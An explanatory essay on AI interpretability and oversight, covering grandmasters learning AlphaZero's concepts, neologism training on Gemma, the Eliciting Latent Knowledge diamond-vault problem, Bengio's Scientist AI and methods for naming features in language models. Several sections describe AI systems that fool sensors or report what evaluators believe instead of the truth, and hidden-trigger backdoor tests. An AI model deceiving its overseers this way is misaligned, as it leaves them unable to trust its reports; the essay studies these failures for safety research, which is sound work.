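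AlphaGo can't be the whole cause, because the rise began around 2008, when Go programs were much weaker. The players also haven't simply copied where engines put their stones. Since 2016, they have played slightly closer to the previous move and more often in contact with enemy stones, whereas a mixed group of tournament engines does the opposite. They still find complicated positions hard, and their error rate climbs through the later middlegame, while the engines' rate appears to stay low. A profession can evidently adopt part of a machine's style without gaining all the skill behind it or having a word for what it has adopted.

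### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues think that people do need new words. They argue that understanding AI is hard without them, partly because people and machines divide the world into different concepts, as AlphaGo's 37th move illustrates, and partly because it is difficult to choose a level of detail. A full record of a network's calculations is exact but incomprehensible, while a summary such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage" is easy to understand but too vague to predict a move.

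Their third reason is confirmation bias. Researchers hope to find human-like concepts in networks and are quick to recognise them. In 2017, OpenAI found a single unit, later known as the "sentiment neuron", whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would label it something like "sentiment-M", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out. Such a label would also help keep readers from mistaking a "bone spur" value that contains other information for the ordinary human concept.

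Their method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word in the model. The word is put into ordinary requests, each paired with one response that fits its intended meaning and one that doesn't. Training adjusts the embedding to make the first response more likely and the second less likely. The rest of the model is unchanged, so it behaves exactly as before when the word is absent. Like the search for AlphaZero's concepts, the method learns from contrasts between preferred and rejected examples.

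They tried three words on Gemma, a language model from Google:

- *Length.* When asked for an answer of 400 to 600 words, or 600 to 1,000, the ordinary model never complied on the test questions. It complied much more often when a trained word replaced "ensure" in the request.
- *Diversity.* The model had to guess a hidden number from 1 to 9. It nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 attempts had only about a 20% chance of success. Random guessing reaches 69% after ten attempts. The new word made the guesses far more varied.
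- *The model's own idea of a good answer.* The researchers trained this word on answers that Gemma itself had rated highly or poorly. Requests for "extremely good" answers in this sense received an average rating of 3.8 from Gemma, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones.

The first two words teach a human concept to a machine. Only the third teaches people a machine's concept, which is what an overseer would want, and it taught them only a little. A "good" tiramisu recipe was effusive, while a "not good" one was a refusal to give any recipe, which fits Gemma's tendency to rate refusals very low.

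### Asking the model what a word means

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven simple concepts, including flattery, short answers and wrong answers. On average, adding a word to a request moved the model 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to that of the training examples. They then asked the model to describe each word, although its training had included no descriptions. They tested a description by putting it in the request in place of the word and checking whether it had the same effect.

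On average, a long description, which a stronger model compiled from answers to twelve questions, achieved 83%, and the best single-word synonym achieved 39%. Some descriptions failed. One word made the model use "like" more often, and its description achieved only 32%, compared with 103% for the word itself.

A description can pass this test without being true. For the word trained on incorrect answers, the description called for confused, unhelpful or misspelled replies, or ones made up of random characters. It produced more incorrectness than the training examples had (127%). But an overseer who read it would watch for gibberish and could miss a well-written answer with the wrong facts.

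Some synonyms, which Hewitt and colleagues call machine-only synonyms, worked for no reason that people could see. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Gemini, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4.

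They also trained words for three concepts together: short answers, answers with more numbers, and answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than a reference answer. The last has no obvious human name, so it is the closest of the three to a real machine concept. The new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the request included five examples instead. For all three concepts at once, the combined score was 0.48 with the new words and 0.39 with examples, so neither method was reliable.

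### Are new words necessary?

A longer description in existing words may work as well as a new word. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compared new words with plain instructions on another language model, Mistral 7B. For short answers, the two were about equal, closing 95.5% and 94.8% of the gap. For child-friendly answers, the plain instruction did better, at 85.7% against 69.2%. Using both new words in one request reduced the child-friendliness score to 23.4%, which suggests that new words may not combine as freely as existing ones.

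These tests favour plain instructions, because English already has words for "short" and "suitable for children". The grandmasters' comments are more relevant. One explained in ordinary terms that a quiet queen move by AlphaZero prevented a knight move, guarded a point in White's position and prepared a pawn advance. Existing words were enough for that move, but nobody has managed to say in general when such moves are right. *AI Finds A Way* notes that game-playing models can now explain their moves in English, so explanations of single moves should become easier to get. An overseer would still have to check that the stated reasons produced the move.

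Hewitt and colleagues concede that a description may exist for any concept, but argue that long descriptions are unwieldy. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house each time they mentioned one, and couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument for giving a short name to a concept people already grasp, but a name helps much less when they don't grasp the concept. "Lack" is as short as "house", but knowing the word doesn't help a person understand why it works.

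The need for new words also depends on whether AI systems' concepts become more or less like people's as the systems become more capable. Optimists point out that language models have come to share many more human concepts as they have grown. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap between human and machine concepts could narrow as machines approach human ability and widen once they pass it, because people don't know how to do what only a superhuman system can. The evidence from chess is mixed. AlphaZero learned many human concepts without being shown any. But *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a network of grandmaster strength, human concepts such as control of the centre could be identified with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. This suggests that a network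 can start from human concepts and choose its moves using something else. The result compares layers of one network, so it doesn't show that stronger networks have less human-like concepts.

The most serious difficulty for an overseer is that people can control a model without understanding it. Hewitt and colleagues count a new word as a success if it lets people communicate usefully, for example by getting the answers they want. "Lack" meets that standard, because an engineer could use it to correct a chatbot's behaviour by shortening its answers. But the engineer couldn't predict what else the word would change, or justify its use to a regulator. The grandmasters, by contrast, could anticipate more of AlphaZero's moves than before but had no word they could use to change them.

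### What chess leaves out

The rules of chess are fixed and both players see the whole board, so anyone who doubts a concept can play enough games to find out whether it wins. Doctors could perhaps learn from examples to recognise whatever feature of an X-ray raises the knee pain score. Testing them on new X-rays would show whether they could predict the score, but not whether the feature causes pain.

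The teachability filter doesn't help with this, because it measures how often a student comes to agree with its teacher. Agreement is a good sign when the teacher is AlphaZero, which plays better than any of its students. But an AI trained on the medical literature of 2005 could have taught doctors just as efficiently that raising HDL prevents heart attacks, a claim that later trials didn't support.

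Even a correct concept may not suit the person who learns it. AlphaZero is designed to find the best possible moves, while human players also take advantage of an opponent's tiredness or lack of time. A plan that works only if every later move is exact could be right for AlphaZero but a mistake for a person who can't calculate that far. A surgeon or pilot who borrowed one step of a machine's plan might also be unable to carry out the rest.

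Schut and colleagues chose players from the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players because they expected them to be close enough to AlphaZero's level to learn from examples alone. Even these grandmasters missed more than half of the puzzles after the teaching. Schut and colleagues note that other groups may need different teaching. Most overseers of AI are less expert than the system in at least part of its work, and few could spend five hours learning three or four of the thousands of concepts a large model might contain.

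The players also gained a skill rather than a statement of the concepts. A hospital could train a few specialists to recognise an AI's unnamed concepts and test them regularly on new cases. Those specialists might catch errors that nobody else could. But a patient who challenged a decision would learn only that an expert had looked at the scan and agreed with the machine, which would give the patient nothing more to dispute.

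## The diamond in the vault: translating an AI's model of the world for an overseer

The grandmasters tried to learn AlphaZero's concepts, but most overseers would rather have an AI that answers their questions in ordinary words, whatever variables it uses internally. Such answers help only if they reflect what the AI has worked out, not just what would sound right to the person asking. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a thought experiment about a diamond to explain why this is hard to ensure.

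### An AI that guards a diamond

A diamond sits in a vault full of sensors and machinery that its owner can't operate, so an AI operates them. For each possible sequence of actions, a neural network called the predictor forecasts what a camera in the vault will show. People judge which forecasts look good, another model learns to copy their judgements, and the AI takes the actions whose forecast that model rates highest.

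The ratings depend only on the video, so a plan that lets a thief replace the diamond with a perfect fake looks just as good as one that keeps it safe. More cameras would make deception harder, but a sufficiently capable AI might find a plan that fools them all, and the owner would have to keep adding sensors to stay ahead of it.

The predictor probably contains the information that the video leaves out. If it correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief tampers with the camera, it must represent the tampering somehow. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training an AI to report such information when people can't observe the facts themselves. Christiano and colleagues imagine adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal values to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They consider only plain questions with clear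 answers, so that nobody can blame a wrong answer on disagreement about what "diamond" means.

### Two reporters that give the same answers in training

The obvious way to train a reporter is to ask it about situations that people fully understand, reward correct answers, and hope it also answers harder questions honestly. But two very different reporters could get a perfect score on the training questions.

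The direct translator converts the AI's variables into human ones. Suppose the predictor records what is at every point in space, while the owner thinks in terms of a single variable, the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a thief's bag". The direct translator finds the points the diamond occupies and reports which of these places they are in.

The human simulator uses only the planned actions and the forecast video to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer. The table shows how each reporter would answer "Is the diamond in the vault?"

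| Situation | Truth | Direct translator | Human simulator | Could it be in the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No | Yes |
| A thief tapes a photograph over the camera, and its edge is visible | No | No | No | Yes |
| A thief feeds the camera a flawless false image | No | No | Yes | No, because people would give the wrong label |

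The reporters give different answers only in the last row, so testing them on more cases like the first three would never tell them apart. If some labels are wrong, training may favour the human simulator. Suppose people label 1,000 videos and a thief fools them in ten. A perfect human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while a perfect direct translator matches 990.

A model trained to answer questions using only human judgement may therefore give answers that match what people believe instead of what is true. An owner who used a human simulator to screen the AI's plans would still approve the ones that fool people. Showing the owner the predictor's own variables wouldn't help much either, because they might be an accurate record of millions of points in space, or of something much stranger, and the owner would have no way to find the diamond in it.

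### Better labels and their limits

Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that works however the predictor happens to represent the world. They propose a method, try to invent a case that defeats it, and start again if they succeed. Three of their proposals would give the reporter better labels:

1. *Let someone operate the vault and label their own tricks.* The camera's software might have 100 flaws that a person could find. If the operator exploits flaw 9 and an observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90, the observer sees nothing wrong, and a reporter that simulates the observer gets the label wrong. But a reporter that simulates someone who checks all 100 gets it right, and would still miss a flaw that no human could find.
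2. *Use AI assistants to improve people's understanding.* People could then label harder cases. But it may take far more computation to explain something than to train a network to predict it. A network might predict how a protein folds long before anyone can explain why it folds that way, so people's understanding could lag behind the predictor's.
3. *Have people adopt the AI's model of the world.* They would search for the model that makes the best predictions and use it themselves. But the best model might have no variable for "diamond" or "thief". People could use it to forecast the video and still be unable to label the diamond as safe or stolen.

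The third proposal fails because of an ontology mismatch, a difference between the variables in which an AI models the world and those in which people do. Christiano and colleagues describe three kinds:

- *The AI's variables are more detailed.* People think about solid objects, while the AI might track atoms.
- *The AI's variables are more abstract.* It might make long-term forecasts from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes or wants.
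- *The AI's variables are neither.* They might not fit into any hierarchy of detail, or even be what a person would recognise as concepts.

In the first kind, the positions of atoms determine whether a diamond is in the vault, just as the motions of a gas's molecules determine its temperature. A translation therefore exists, even if it is very long. In the second kind, an overseer may ask what one person wants, which the AI never needed to represent. The AI could still predict what that person would say, and a reporter might pass off this prediction as the answer.

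The third kind worries Christiano and colleagues most. They point out that large language models contain some structures that researchers recognise and many that they don't. Such mismatches should be rare if the natural abstraction hypothesis is right that capable minds tend to converge on the same concepts, but the evidence for it is mixed.

### Penalties for the wrong reporter

If the labels can't separate the two reporters, training could include a penalty that affects the human simulator more than the direct translator. Penalising complexity seems promising, because the human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason to answer even one question, while the direct translator needs only a mapping between two sets of variables.

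But the direct translator gets longer as the predictor's model moves further from ours, while the human simulator stays the same size. Suppose the human simulator takes 50 pages to write out. The direct translator might take 5 pages if the predictor represents solid objects, 30 if it represents molecules and 80 if it represents physical fields. A penalty on length would then favour the translator in the first two cases but fail in the third, favouring the human simulator when the predictor's model is least like ours and the owner most needs a translation.

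Another idea is to penalise a reporter for relying on results that the predictor computes late. The predictor computes the video last, and the direct translator doesn't need it. But a thief might tamper with the camera first and steal the diamond only if nobody could notice. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the thief might still not take it. A reporter that answers as early as possible could therefore be predicting what people will believe.

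Penalising slow computation is more promising, because the translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. Penalising inconsistency is also more promising, because if two situations are nearly identical except that the tampering is visible in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that one looks suspicious. Christiano and colleagues found possible ways around both penalties but did not prove that the penalties must fail. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a solution for the worst case exists at about 50%.

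### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the problem into mathematics. They call an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it is the one the AI itself considers most probable. Their "evaluation simulator" gives whatever answer the evaluator believes, whether the evaluator is a person or some other source of feedback. They prove two main results:

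- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an AI can learn to predict, every AI that earns the highest possible reward in all conditions is an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. This holds for any training method that is indifferent between equally capable systems.

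The second result is narrower than the word "impossibility" in the title suggests. It shows that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee honesty, but not how often training would produce a dishonest system. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine a network's internal values or favour honest systems in some other way.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under oversight that ranges from weak to strong, then asking it for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. It cites a 2022 study by Burns and colleagues, who found directions in language models' internal values that tracked whether statements were true, without using labels. This suggests that the information is often there to elicit. But people also believe most of the true statements in such tests, so a direction could separate true statements from false ones by tracking what people believe.

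Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its evaluators use the same set of variables. Their result therefore shows that honest reporting is difficult even without an ontology mismatch. When there is a mismatch, they note, it isn't clear what an honest answer would be to a question about something that has no counterpart in the AI's model.

### The wrong dictionary can still fit the answers

Even a reporter that translates instead of simulating people could give words the wrong meanings. In logic, a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which specifies what its words refer to. A reporter trained to agree with people could interpret "diamond" as almost anything in the predictor, as long as the sentences that people accept are true under that interpretation.

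Christiano and colleagues imagine a translator that checks for the diamond by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. Suppose the predictor has a million yes-or-no variables, which form about 500 billion pairs, and people have labelled 20 situations by whether the diamond is there. If the variables behaved like independent coin tosses, about 477,000 pairs would be equal in exactly the situations where people answered "yes" (500 billion / 2²⁰), but at most a few of those pairs would have anything to do with the diamond.

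With 60 labels, matches by luck would almost disappear. But a reporter that can combine more variables has far more rules to choose from. It could even make up a new interpretation for each question to suit the answer that people expect. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in standard logic is true under some interpretation, so as long as people's answers don't contradict one another, some interpretation makes them all true.

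This objection shows that fitting people's answers isn't enough, but it doesn't show that training would find such a contrived dictionary. Penalising complexity should rule out many of these dictionaries. Researchers could also reward the reporter for agreeing with experts who have traced what the predictor's variables do. The reporter would copy those experts' mistakes, but its answers would have to depend on how the predictor works.

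### Noticing an unusual reason without translating it

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests a way to warn the owner without translating the predictor's variables. Researchers would start with many cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is really there, and find an explanation of how the predictor's calculations produce that image. When the predictor forecasts the same image in a new case, they would test whether that explanation still applies and warn the owner if it doesn't.

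For a predictor that simulates physics, the usual explanation for the diamond's appearance on video might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image stays the same but the explanation fails, because the atoms moved. It would fail even if the fake were an atom-for-atom copy, because atoms normally stay in place when small disturbances can't shift them, and here a large disturbance happened to end with the same arrangement.

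The method needs a precise definition of "explanation", which the centre said in 2022 it didn't yet have. It also needs a way to find such explanations in real networks, which may not be possible. The original cases must be free of hidden tampering, or the method could count tampering as one of the normal reasons. Harmless surprises would also cause false alarms, such as the owner taking the diamond out to polish it and putting it back between frames.

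Researchers can test the idea on easier problems where they know the right answer. They might secretly train a network to produce large outputs whenever its input contains a hidden trigger, then check whether a detector can tell those outputs from ordinary large ones. With a language model, they might try to tell whether a character in a story answers a question wrongly because the model can't answer it or because the model predicts that the character couldn't.

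An alarm would help an overseer notice that something was wrong, but it wouldn't identify the problem. The owner could then reject the AI's plan or inspect the vault in person. A patient whose diagnosis set off a similar alarm would learn only that the AI had reached the diagnosis in an unusual way.

### An AI whose hidden variables are sentences

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of neural networks, proposes to build an AI whose hidden variables have names from the start. He founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop this system, called the Scientist AI. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give its most detailed mathematical description. Each of its variables is a statement that is either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". The system works in four stages:

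1. *Separate facts from claims.* Software marks measurements, proven theorems and the outputs of computer programs as facts. It records nearly everything else as a claim, in the form "this person wrote X on this date".
2. *Estimate whether each claim is true.* When the system explains why someone wrote X, it must consider "X is true" as one possible cause and give it a probability.
3. *Suggest other causes.* A component called the Explainer proposes further statements that might account for the data, and a component called the Predictor estimates how likely they are.
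4. *Check the answer before releasing it.* A guardrail asks the Predictor how likely the answer is to cause harm, and withholds it if the risk is too high.

In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true, whereas a language model first learns to predict the next words in a text. If the internet filled up with posts saying that the Earth is flat, the Predictor should learn more about the people who write such posts and very little about the Earth.

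The same reasoning applies to the vault. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone has stolen the diamond. A guard writes "the diamond is safe" on 99% of nights when it is safe and on 60% of nights when a thief has fooled him. If he writes this, the probability that the diamond is safe rises from 90% to about 94%. A pressure plate under the diamond then gives an abnormal reading, which happens 90% of the time after a theft and 1% of the time otherwise. The probability falls to about 14%, even though the guard's claim hasn't changed. The owner could therefore get different answers by asking what the guard would write and asking whether the diamond is there.

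This design also represents the world with structural causal models, in which facts usually cause claims. Whether the diamond is there affects what the guard writes, but changing the guard's words wouldn't bring the diamond back. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to favour real facts as explanations because one fact can account for many people's statements. "The compound is toxic" might explain a laboratory report, a warning label and a newspaper article, which the system would otherwise have to explain separately.

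Stating variables in words doesn't ensure that they are the right causal variables, though. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish a model in which mass in kilograms determines mass in pounds from one in which the reverse is true. They also leave for later how coarse and detailed variables fit together. "Lowering this patient's total cholesterol will prevent a heart attack" is an ordinary English sentence, but its truth depends on how doctors lower the total. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Bengio said that the system should become less certain when a statement has several interpretations. It ought therefore to answer "unknown" to the cholesterol claim, which would be a useful warning.

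Causes without names are harder to translate. The system's language includes mathematics and computer code, so the system could in principle describe the unnamed feature in knee X-rays, perhaps exactly, with a long program that a doctor couldn't read.

### What the Scientist AI guarantees

Bengio and colleagues compare the Predictor with the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach from the same data and starting assumptions. They call the Predictor honest if it approximates these probabilities and doesn't adjust its answers to influence events. Honest answers can still be wrong. If the data contain no sign of a certain kind of theft, even the ideal reasoner will miss it.

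They prove that the Predictor's confident mistakes, relative to this ideal, become rare with enough training. A mistake might be, for example, giving a statement a probability above 95% when the ideal reasoner would give it less than 90%. They assume that the Predictor gets closer and closer to the ideal on nearly all the questions people ask. The result follows mostly from this assumption, because each such mistake requires a gap of more than five percentage points, and gaps that large become rare as the Predictor approaches the ideal.

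Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, says this would be enough for safety. The system might answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the truth, but people could trust it when it was confident. They would reject any action it couldn't confidently say was safe.

This rule is sensible, but the proof covers the questions people ask as a whole, so the system can still be confidently wrong about rare ones. A theft that fools every observer is probably rare, and a thief or another AI might look for a question the system gets wrong. Bengio and colleagues exclude such attacks from their guarantee.

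A second result concerns the risk that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Bengio and colleagues prove that

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous systems among randomly initialised Predictors that fit the data equally well. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous system would be at most one in a billion.

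Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Bengio compares this to winning a game of Go by playing at random. If one move in 100 is good and a player needs 100 good moves, the chance of winning is 1 in 10²⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues also argue that C is small because training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. The inequality is proven, but nobody has measured R or C for a real system.

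The result also doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents that someone builds around the Predictor. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the mathematical guarantees require training a system from scratch, so developers who adapted an existing language model wouldn't get them.

### When a variable stops meaning what its words say

An audience member at Bengio's 2025 talk asked which part of the plan might be hardest. Bengio replied that the meaning of a hidden variable might drift away from the words used to describe it. He has arguments that this shouldn't happen but can't completely rule it out.

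Bengio and colleagues give those arguments in their later paper. The variable "the diamond is in the vault" has to help explain paraphrases, translations, measurements and statements that contradict it. A variable with a different meaning would fit some of this evidence badly, and the system would need extra complexity to compensate, which training penalises. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues likewise expect the reuse of words in many contexts to fix what each variable means.

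This should prevent gross errors, such as a "diamond" variable that tracks eggs, but it would be less effective against a meaning that is almost right. Suppose the variable comes to mean "a careful investigator with all the records would conclude that the diamond is in the vault". It would behave properly in every language and logical inference, and it would differ from what a guard wrote, since a careful investigator can catch a guard's mistakes. It would be wrong only when the theft fools the investigator too. Bengio and colleagues reply in effect that the true meaning is simpler, but the vault report shows that the simpler reporter may not be honest.

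Concept bottleneck models have a similar problem when the variable labeled "bone spur" comes to carry information about something else. Researchers can compare that variable with a radiologist's labels, but for many of the Scientist AI's most useful variables there would be no correct labels to use for comparison.

Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether the system responds consistently to paraphrases and translations, recognises contradictions, and distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X". In the 2025 talk, Bengio also suggested checking that its variables have the meanings an ordinary language model assigns them. These tests could reveal that the system uses a word oddly, but they would be much less likely to reveal the investigator's version of "diamond", because that version departs from ordinary usage only when people are wrong about the facts.

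### Objections and evidence so far

Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to systems like the Scientist AI, but it isn't obvious that the second theorem applies to the 2026 design. The theorem covers training methods that are indifferent between equally capable systems. Bengio and colleagues instead require an objective that only the ideal probabilities can minimise, so an evaluation simulator that gave different probabilities would score worse. However, Bengio and colleagues don't supply a finished training method that meets this requirement, or a finished algorithm for separating facts from claims.

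The system might also contain information that never appears in its sentences. Bengio and colleagues concede that, for this reason, the problem of eliciting latent knowledge "is not fully resolved." They argue that hidden goals could do serious harm only through a long series of coordinated errors, which their safety result makes unlikely. That may limit the danger, but it wouldn't help an owner who wants to know what the network represents about the diamond.

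Other critics doubt that the system could learn causes at all, because it would run no experiments of its own and would learn from a fixed set of data, where correlations can mislead, as the barometer's did. But the data would include records of other people's experiments, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system could also learn from what happened when other agents acted. It could estimate which new experiment would best distinguish two theories, and people could then run it. The objection is strongest where nobody has yet done the right experiments, which is also where the causal variables are most likely to have no names.

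LawZero doesn't appear to have published experimental results for the Scientist AI. Fornasiere and colleagues write that tests of its components are under way. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate those components at scale. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the plans include training small models from scratch and adapting existing ones, to see whether they become more honest without becoming less capable.

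A useful experiment would recreate the last row of the vault table. Researchers could simulate thousands of vaults, hide some of the thefts from every simulated witness, and train the system on the witnesses' statements and the sensor readings. They would know where each diamond was, so they could check whether "the diamond is in the vault" depended on the diamond's location or only on what the witnesses believed.

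## Naming the features inside language models

The Scientist AI's hidden variables would be sentences from the start. Today's language models instead compute with activations, long lists of numbers that change from layer to layer, and researchers have to name them afterwards. Activations are causes inside the model, and researchers can overwrite them, which should make it easier to test whether a name is right. But many names in use rest on weaker evidence than such a test would provide.

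### Three ways to find "sentiment"

A probe, like the ones used to look for forces inside the planet-predicting networks, is usually a weighted sum of activations. To find sentiment, researchers collect reviews that people have marked as positive or negative, record the model's activations for each one, and look for weights that give the positive reviews higher scores.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild a language model's activations from a much longer list of features. A penalty keeps nearly all the features at zero for any one text. A person or another language model then reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and names the feature, for example "positive sentiment".

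Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. Researchers add a chosen direction v, scaled by a strength α, so that the activations h become h + αv. If the model's reviews become more positive as α rises, researchers might call v the sentiment direction.

All three can go wrong in the same way. Imagine a model with only two activations, one for sentiment and one for topic. Every review in the data is either a happy one about a restaurant, with activations (1, 1), or an angry one about a plumber, with activations (−1, −1). Three different probes fit these reviews perfectly:

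| Probe weights | Happy restaurant review | Angry plumber review | New case: happy plumber review |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), sentiment only | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| (0, 1), topic only | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| (½, ½), a mixture | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Only the sentiment probe correctly classifies the happy customer's review of the plumber. A sparse autoencoder would probably not separate sentiment from topic either. It can describe each original review with one feature, "happy restaurant" or "angry plumber", while separate features for sentiment and topic would require two, so the sparsity penalty favours the merged features. Steering the model along the mixture of sentiment and topic would make its text more cheerful, but also more about food.

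Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) show in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that the difficulty remains even for a method with a mathematical guarantee. Sparse shift autoencoders learn from pairs of texts that differ in some unknown set of concepts. Under certain conditions, they provably recover the concepts that vary, apart from their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together, the method can't separate them. More pairs of the same kind won't help, because researchers need pairs in which one changes without the other.

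### What each result supports

Joshi and colleagues sort researchers' claims about features using the distinction between observing and intervening. Probing a model is observing, like reading a barometer, while steering it is intervening, like moving the barometer's needle.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts sentiment | Sentiment can be read off from that layer | Whether the model uses it |
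| A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations accurately | These features describe the activations compactly | Whether other features would do equally well |
| The label "positive sentiment" predicts when a feature will be active | The label fits the texts that activate the feature | Whether the feature affects the output |
| Steering makes the output more positive | Changing this direction changes behaviour in the cases tested | What else it changes, and whether the model normally uses it |

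The claim that a model computes with sentiment needs more evidence than any single row provides. The direction should still work on kinds of text that researchers didn't use to find it, and changing it should affect little besides sentiment. It should also affect the rest of the computation as sentiment would. If the model has to predict whether a customer will come back, reversing the sentiment should change that prediction but not the model's answer about what the customer ate.

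Researchers also need to try removing the direction. A successful steering experiment shows that changing the direction is enough to alter the output, but the model might be able to produce the same result without it. It is even harder to tell whether one particular answer depended on sentiment, because that depends on what the model would have answered otherwise, which in turn depends on what else is held fixed.

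Automatic labels are the weakest evidence. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues, which found that such labels could score well even on random networks, which have learned nothing. This is probably because an untrained network still passes on information about the words it receives. A feature that responds to "delicious" and "wonderful" could get the label "positive sentiment" even if the network does nothing with sentiment. Trained networks can have a similar problem. Pierucci and colleagues describe experiments by Menon and colleagues on artificial languages, in which some sparse-autoencoder features tracked recognisable properties of the input but had little effect on the computation.

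Researchers often drop these distinctions when they write up their results. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that readers could take about half to mean more than the evidence supported. They based this partly on verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely, so the study is better evidence about wording than about whether the findings are wrong.

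### When any network matches any algorithm

Causal abstraction seems like a way to settle the matter because it tests whether a coarse description gives the right results under intervention. Researchers write down an algorithm they think the network follows. They run the network on two inputs, take the activations that supposedly represent one of the algorithm's variables in the first run, and copy them into the second. Then they check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

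A variable may be spread across many activations, so researchers usually translate the activations into new coordinates before the swap and translate them back afterwards. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this translation can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak conditions any network matches any algorithm, which makes the test meaningless.

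Two of the conditions suggest why. Different inputs must produce different activations, and some set of activations must lead to each possible output. A sufficiently complicated translation can therefore identify the input from its activations and compute the algorithm's variables itself. After the swap, it can set the activations to values that produce the required answer, so the network contributes little except a record of the input.

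Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this with a task in which a model has to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to" with the right name. Their translations reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights. They could also match the algorithm to small trained models that could not do the task. The example of the diamond in the vault has the same problem, because a contrived dictionary could make almost any internal variables agree with people's answers.

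Allowing only linear translations, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of activations, removes the problem because they are too simple to run the algorithm themselves. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and some evidence suggests that they don't always. Pierucci and colleagues mention a study that found weekdays and months arranged in circles inside language models. An overseer can't work out from any single weighted sum which day a point on the circle stands for.

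Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a translation is allowed to be, but comparing networks still helps. In one family of models, the translation needed for a perfect match became simpler during training. So if a simple translation works on a trained network but fails on an untrained copy, that is reasonable evidence that training produced something like the algorithm.

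### Turning activations into prose

Labeling features one at a time can leave a researcher with thousands of names and no account of how the features fit together. Anthropic writes in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that tools such as sparse autoencoders "don't speak for themselves". In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead translate a model's activations into ordinary prose.

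They train two copies of the language model they want to study. The verbalizer receives the activations at one point in a text and writes a short explanation of them. The reconstructor sees only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activations. Nobody has a correct explanation to use as a comparison, so the training improves the match between the original and rebuilt activations:

share recovered = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average)

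The share was about 0.3 to 0.4 before this training and 0.6 to 0.8 afterwards. A share of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30% of the squared error from always guessing the average.

In some early runs, the explanations turned into garbled text even as the match improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained the verbalizer on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic language model. They had asked Claude to imagine what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. This training probably biases the verbalizer toward familiar ideas before it has learned anything about the activations.

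The two copies don't seem to have developed a secret code, since paraphrasing an explanation or translating it into French reduced the share recovered only slightly. But a readable explanation can still be false. One wrongly described a passage about Korean historical records as mentioning a source called the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Broad themes were more reliable than such details, and so were claims that recurred at several neighbouring points in the text. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

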